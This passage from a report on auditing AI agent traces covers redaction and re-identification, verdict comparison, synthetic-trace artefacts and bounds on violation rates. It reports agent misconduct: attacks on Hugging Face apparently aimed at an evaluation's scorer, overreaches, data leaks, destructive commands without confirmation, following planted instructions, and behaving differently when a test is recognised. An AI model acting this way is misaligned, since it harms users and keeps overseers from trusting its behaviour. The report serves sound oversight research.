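Ordinary redaction removed the comparison that the diagnostic program needed, but missed identifiers in encoded form, such as an email address inside a notification. The attacker's program combined fragments with complete identifiers and could single out the right customer in 225 of the 240 redacted runs. It managed this in only 65 of the original runs, because other customers' names were also visible there and produced ties.

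The zeros in the table may not hold for real traces, because Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonym software for the same forms of identifier that the attacker's program searched for. A real trace could contain an unfamiliar form and still reveal a name. Numbers can also reveal identity. An attacker who knew how many rows each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever treatment the traces had received. Similarly, a count of 47 overdue invoices for "customer C" would identify that customer to anybody who knew which customer had 47. Removing certain counts from the version that states only whether records match stopped the row-count attack, and the diagnostic program's repairs still worked. But an auditor might need those counts to check a rule about quantities, such as a limit on how many records an agent may read.

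Companies also have to choose how long a pseudonym lasts. If "customer C" means the same person in every trace, an auditor can see that an agent has repeatedly mishandled one customer's data, but an attacker can combine the traces into a profile of that customer. Using new pseudonyms for each run makes profiling harder, but it also hides repeated mishandling from the auditor.

### Comparing verdicts before and after

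*RedAct* (2026), which redacts traces to protect a company's working methods, reports that final answers, tool names and certain other evidence remained at 91.0% to 96.6% of their original levels. That is useful to know, but a trace can keep 95% of its fields and lose the one that decides the verdict. An auditor needs a direct comparison of verdicts. The procedure below is a suggestion, not an established method:

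1. Collect traces in which people have labelled the individual calls, and include some matched pairs.
2. Run the checker on the original traces and save its verdict for each call and rule.
3. Sanitise the traces and run the same checker again with the same settings.
4. If the checker is a model judge, repeat both runs several times to see how much its verdicts vary anyway.
5. Count the changed verdicts separately for each rule and each direction of change.

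If a violation is judged compliant after sanitisation, nobody will investigate it, which is worse than an undecidable verdict that somebody has to investigate. Suppose that 100 violations become 90 violations, 8 undecidable verdicts and 2 compliant ones. Reporting only a 90% preservation rate would hide the 2 cases that matter most.

*Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* used the same design for a different purpose, running one fixed model on the same 4,898 cases with and without redaction so that differences between cases couldn't explain a change in results. For permissions, the company that holds the original traces has to run the comparison, but it can publish the counts without publishing the traces. It should also use the checker that will read the sanitised version. When Xu and colleagues tried a second, independently written diagnostic program on 42 faulty runs, it succeeded in all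 42 with pseudonyms but in only 39 with the statements about matching records.

### Habits of the generator

A checker can learn patterns specific to the software that generated its test traces. Some of the sample traces in Li and colleagues' paper store planted text in a field called "_injected_instruction". The field appears in both safe and unsafe samples, so it doesn't reveal the verdict, but it does show a judge where to find the planted text, which real attackers don't label. Li and colleagues also note that their invented users tend to put all the background into one request, whereas real users may give less or spread it over several messages.

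*DRAFT* (2026) lists two further problems with synthetic traces. Invented tools may be simpler than real ones, and automatic quality filters can remove borderline cases. A judge most needs testing on these cases, such as whether "clean up the PR" permits overwriting shared history.

The evidence on whether findings from synthetic traces hold for real ones is mixed. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 additional synthetic traces, and its accuracy on an older test, R-Judge, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. They describe R-Judge as a collection of real agent records and conclude that the training carries over to real traces. Qu and colleagues, however, describe the R-Judge traces as hand-written. If Qu and colleagues are right, the gain shows only that training on one kind of artificial trace helped with another. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found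 that monitors tuned on synthetic traces improved in more realistic tests, but those tests did not include agents in production.

Other results are less encouraging. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trained guard models on generated policies and tool calls. The guards improved on similar tests but rejected many legitimate calls in a second simulated environment. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026), which studies how agents choose skills, compared the scores of 1,116 real runs with those of 8,858 synthetic examples. At one point on the scale, the share scoring at or below that point differed by 31 percentage points between the two sets. The study isn't about auditing, but it shows how much synthetic data can differ from real data even after an attempt to match them.

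The closest comparison for auditing is Anthropic's test of auto mode, in which the judge missed a larger share of real overreaches than of synthetic examples of data leaks. The two sets contained different kinds of violation, so the gap may have little to do with one set being synthetic. A fair comparison would give the same judge real and synthetic traces with the same kinds of violation, labelled by the same people.

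### Clues that a task is a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. Invented company names, unusually tidy data or a forbidden shortcut in plain view could all reveal the test. People usually worry that the agent will behave better when it thinks it is being watched, which would make test results too optimistic. Test results can also be too pessimistic. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly studying their evaluation's scorer, as METR's findings suggest, they might not have attacked if there had been no scorer.

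A test's instructions can also alert the agent to the limits being tested. In half of their runs, Jia and colleagues told the agent that actions outside normal operations were "strictly prohibited" and that it should pay attention to the risks of its own actions. In the other half, they told it that it was trusted to work independently within its normal scope. The warning reduced unsafe conduct in most categories. A company that gives its agents no such warning should look at the results from the runs that omitted it.

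One way to reduce both problems is to start from real work. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 252,557 sanitised sessions from deployed agents in Claude Code and OpenClaw. They searched for points where an agent had done something undesirable, such as running a destructive command without confirmation, and cut the trace just before it. They gave the shortened trace to another model and asked for the next turn. Three model judges scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a reply passed if its average score was at least 4. According to the paper, OpenAI similarly regenerates replies to real conversations before it releases a model.

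Nine leading models had an average pass rate of 26.7%. The rate was 67.9% when the model mainly had to write a valid tool call and 8.1% when it had to check something before going ahead. Every case comes from a point where a deployed agent had already gone wrong, so these figures don't show how often agents fail in everyday use. In a sample of 100 cases, two people both confirmed the undesirable behaviour in 84.

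Because the context comes from a real trace, the model probably has fewer clues that it is being tested. But the test ends after one turn, and none of the actions the model proposes are run. A model that starts by opening a log may next ask for permission or delete the wrong file, so the method can't replace a live run. It also depends on the sanitising having kept the decisive facts.

### What no violations in 100 runs can show

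Suppose an agent completes 100 independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%.

This is a one-sided 95% bound. The two-sided version gives 3.6%, and Wilson's interval gives 3.7%. By any of these methods, a perfect result is compatible with a violation rate as high as 3% to 4%. At 3%, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day would exceed its authority about 30 times a day. Reducing the one-sided bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a violation.

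Small pilots can rule out much less than larger studies. In Shavit's pilot, the undefended agent followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 14% to 17%.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten runs of each of ten tasks may provide little more information than one run of each, because an agent that handles a task correctly once will often do so again. If the task alone determined the result, the one-sided bound would be about 26%, not 3%.

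The bound also assumes that the auditor notices every violation. If the auditor misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to about 6%. And it applies only to tasks like those in the sample. A hundred clean runs on invented invoices don't give a bound on how often the agent commits violations with real ones. A company that wants a bound for real invoices has to have people check a random sample of its own runs.
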